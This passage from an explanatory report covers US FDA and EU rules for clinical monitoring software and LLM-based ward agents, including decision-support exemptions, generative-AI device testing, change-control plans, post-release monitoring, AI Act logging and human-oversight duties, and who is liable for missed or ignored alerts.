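| A daily summary of charted vital signs for the doctor's morning round | Patient summaries; software that interprets a daily blood panel and suggests several options for fluids | Exempt, if the doctor can see the basis for any suggestion |
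| An hourly alert based on the same chart | Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Device |
| An alarm based on the live heart trace | Software that analyses an electrocardiogram to detect an abnormal rhythm | Device |

The company could not make the hourly alert exempt just by checking the chart less often. Even if four-hourly readings did not count as a pattern, the alert would still require an urgent decision. For the heart trace, even a non-urgent weekly report would be a device function if the software produced it by analysing the trace.

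The daily summary would probably also lose its exemption and become a device if the company added a line giving each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. If one product combined all three versions, the FDA would assess the device functions but not the exempt summary, although a fault in shared software could affect both.

### Where lawyers disagree

Law firms differ on how much the January guidance changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, but its assessment also covers new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of an older document on evaluating medical software.

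Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, regard the wording on patterns as a clarification and the treatment of risk scores as the more substantial change. Under the previous (2022) guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease was a device. The FDA has deleted that statement and now intends not to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a score for the risk of future heart attacks and similar events. The FDA would regulate the same score if it covered only the next 24 hours.

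Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency does not explain which longer periods are acceptable. Another example in the guidance, about complications after a lung transplant, covers 90 days and one year. A 12-hour score that pages staff, like Duke's, is clearly on the regulated side, but a one-week score is harder to classify. The agency has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it can reverse that choice. Gonzalez and Newberger add that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them, and they ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety.

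Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should create a framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

### What authorisation asks for

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually submits a 510(k), an application that compares the product with a similar one already on the market. If no similar product exists, the maker can use a slower route called De Novo. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

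Software built on an LLM can pass this process if its role is narrow. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that UpDoc, one of the companies in ADVOCATE, obtained 510(k) clearance in December 2025. Like UpDoc's planned ADVOCATE agent, the product combines an LLM with fixed rules, and clinicians supervise it. However, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc's product had clearance but was not yet on sale.

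On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The agency would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence increases from giving information to directing someone to act, then acting under supervision, and finally acting alone. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is concerned about tools that call for help too often as well as too rarely. An agent could therefore fail a safety test by sending every doubtful patient to intensive care.

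The paper compares testing an AI device to qualifying a doctor. The device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. An agent would also have to show that it recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before irreversible steps. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as a silent trial or, for riskier devices, a study with patients.

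### Different answers to the same case

A conventional deterioration score gives the same result each time it receives the same data, but an LLM agent may not. Suppose an agent recognises a particular case of internal bleeding in nine runs out of ten. Testing the case once has a 10% chance of revealing a failure, while testing it ten times has a 65% chance of revealing at least one. The FDA's proposed tests include repeated runs, reworded inputs and the same information in a different order.

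Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the discussion paper does not explain how a maker should specify the intended behaviour of a device whose outputs vary. Without that specification, nobody can say whether nine correct runs out of ten is good enough. A maker could limit variation according to the harm it could cause, for example by allowing the wording of an alert to vary but not the decision to send it.

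### Updates and preapproved changes

Authorisation covers the version that the FDA reviewed, and a significant change may need a new application. Makers can avoid some of these applications with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA approves the plan along with the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

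A plan for a ward agent might let the maker retrain it once a year. The new version would have to catch at least 80% of deteriorations in a fixed set of past stays, send no more than 0.5 alerts per patient-day, and run silently for two weeks before its alerts reached staff. If it failed any of these tests, the old version would stay in use.

Such a plan works less well when another company supplies the LLM. The supplier may change the model for its own reasons, without knowing that a hospital depends on it to detect bleeding. The device maker could insist on a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. A writer for Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024 that makers repeat a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. The discussion paper also raises the possibility that the LLM's developer could describe the model to the FDA in a confidential file, which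 device makers could then refer to in their applications. Submitting the file would be voluntary.

Lenz notes that under the FDA's current quality rules, the trigger for new checks after release is a design change. Drift without a design change might therefore go unchecked unless the maker's plan includes regular tests.

### Evidence gathered after release

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real decisions, and looking for drift. The agency also asks whether supervisory agents could do some of this work.

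Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests only one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that builds such monitoring systems, so it would benefit from the policy. Lenz is more doubtful that the policy will change much. The FDA has accepted in principle that later data could fill some gaps in the evidence but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to allow this.

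Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more data afterwards has a particular weakness for monitoring agents, because their alerts change the outcomes in live data. Repeating a fixed test avoids that problem but can't show how well the agent performs on new patients. If the FDA accepts this exchange, it would be sensible to still require a silent trial, in which the agent runs on live data but clinicians don't see its alerts.

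None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to adopt these ideas. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely differing advice, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish it in fiscal year 2027 and to draft separate guidance on generative AI.

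The FDA is also looking for better ways to measure how devices perform in hospitals. It has given a contract for this work to ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is recruiting hospitals to help but has not announced a timetable. Its network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports.

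### The European Union

European makers of monitoring software must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation and, in future, the AI Act, which imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

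The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need an outside body's approval under EU product law, including many medical devices. Most software that monitors patients or informs their treatment needs such approval, so a ward agent would normally have to comply from that date. The December 2027 date applies to a list of sensitive uses, including deciding who needs emergency care first, so an agent that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department might have to comply earlier.

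Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their working life. The maker and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act does not specify everything a medical log must contain, so a log could record each dose change and omit when each blood result arrived, the detail that mattered in the case of the late potassium result.

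Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The hospital has to choose people with suitable training and authority. These powers help when the system gives a wrong alert or makes a wrong dose change, but not when it misses an alert, which the hospital would have to find through its own reviews.

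### Who answers for a missed or ignored alert

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The participants expected to hand tasks over to agents but to remain responsible for the results. One physician said that after a mistake it would not be possible to claim, "The AI did it, not me."

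The physicians spoke more about accountability for harm, and the nurses more about having to notice a mistake and step in. One nurse remarked that a patient harmed by AI would come to the staff about it, not to the AI. Another worried that she would never be able to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the agent would still be running. Some participants welcomed the time they might save, but several expected to spend part of it checking the agent's work.

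The participants had volunteered, and they mostly described what they expected, since few hospitals use such agents. The study also can't establish who would be legally responsible. In broad terms, American courts ask whether the clinician acted as a competent colleague would have, whether the hospital took reasonable care, and whether the maker sold a defective product or failed to give a necessary warning. More than one of these parties can be liable for the same injury.

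In the case of the woman on the surgical ward, responsibility depends on what went wrong. If her blood pressure cuff lost its connection and the agent sent no alert, the nurse cannot be faulted for ignoring one. An investigator would ask whether the maker had designed the agent to report missing data, and whether the hospital had arranged for someone to receive that report. If the agent sent an alert to a nurse who had already gone home, the fault probably lies in how the hospital assigns alerts.

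If the nurse on duty read the message and did nothing for two hours, the nurse bears more responsibility. But if the hospital had known for months that 12 of every 13 alerts were false and had neither raised the threshold nor added staff, it would share that responsibility, because it had created conditions in which nurses would predictably stop responding. To show this, the nurse's lawyer would need records of earlier alerts as well as the log for that evening.

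Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strongest for faults that a hospital can't see, such as a change in the underlying LLM, and weaker for thresholds and staffing, which the hospital controls.

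To qualify for the US exemption for decision support, a maker has to design software so that clinicians rely on their own judgement. If a patient is later harmed, the maker can point out that the final decision was the clinician's. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. This should make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation from the maker of a defective agent.

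Hospitals can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance who may intervene. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, urges them to do this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions that need a named person: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and putting it back into service. A night nurse might be allowed to override one alert but not to suspend the agent for the whole ward, so the nurse needs to know whom to call if it starts sending alerts about the wrong patients at 03:00.

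### Research laboratories

No regulator equivalent to the FDA authorises agents that run chemistry experiments or point telescopes. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into use solely for scientific research. The main legal protections are the general rules on workplace safety, hazardous substances and equipment, which apply whether a person or an agent gives the commands.

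In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals to have a written safety plan that specifies which procedures need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could use this requirement to decide which experiments an agent may start without approval. If the heater with the dead sensor injured a chemist, inspectors would examine the employer's precautions, such as whether a separate thermostat could cut the power. The agency would probably have no reason to investigate if only the sample was lost.

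Medical device rules apply again when a laboratory's results concern patients. Under the FDA guidance, software that turns an instrument's signal into a clinical result, such as a potassium level, does not qualify for the decision support exemption. An agent that has run an analyser for years in a research laboratory could therefore need authorisation before a hospital uses it to produce the same measurement for a patient.
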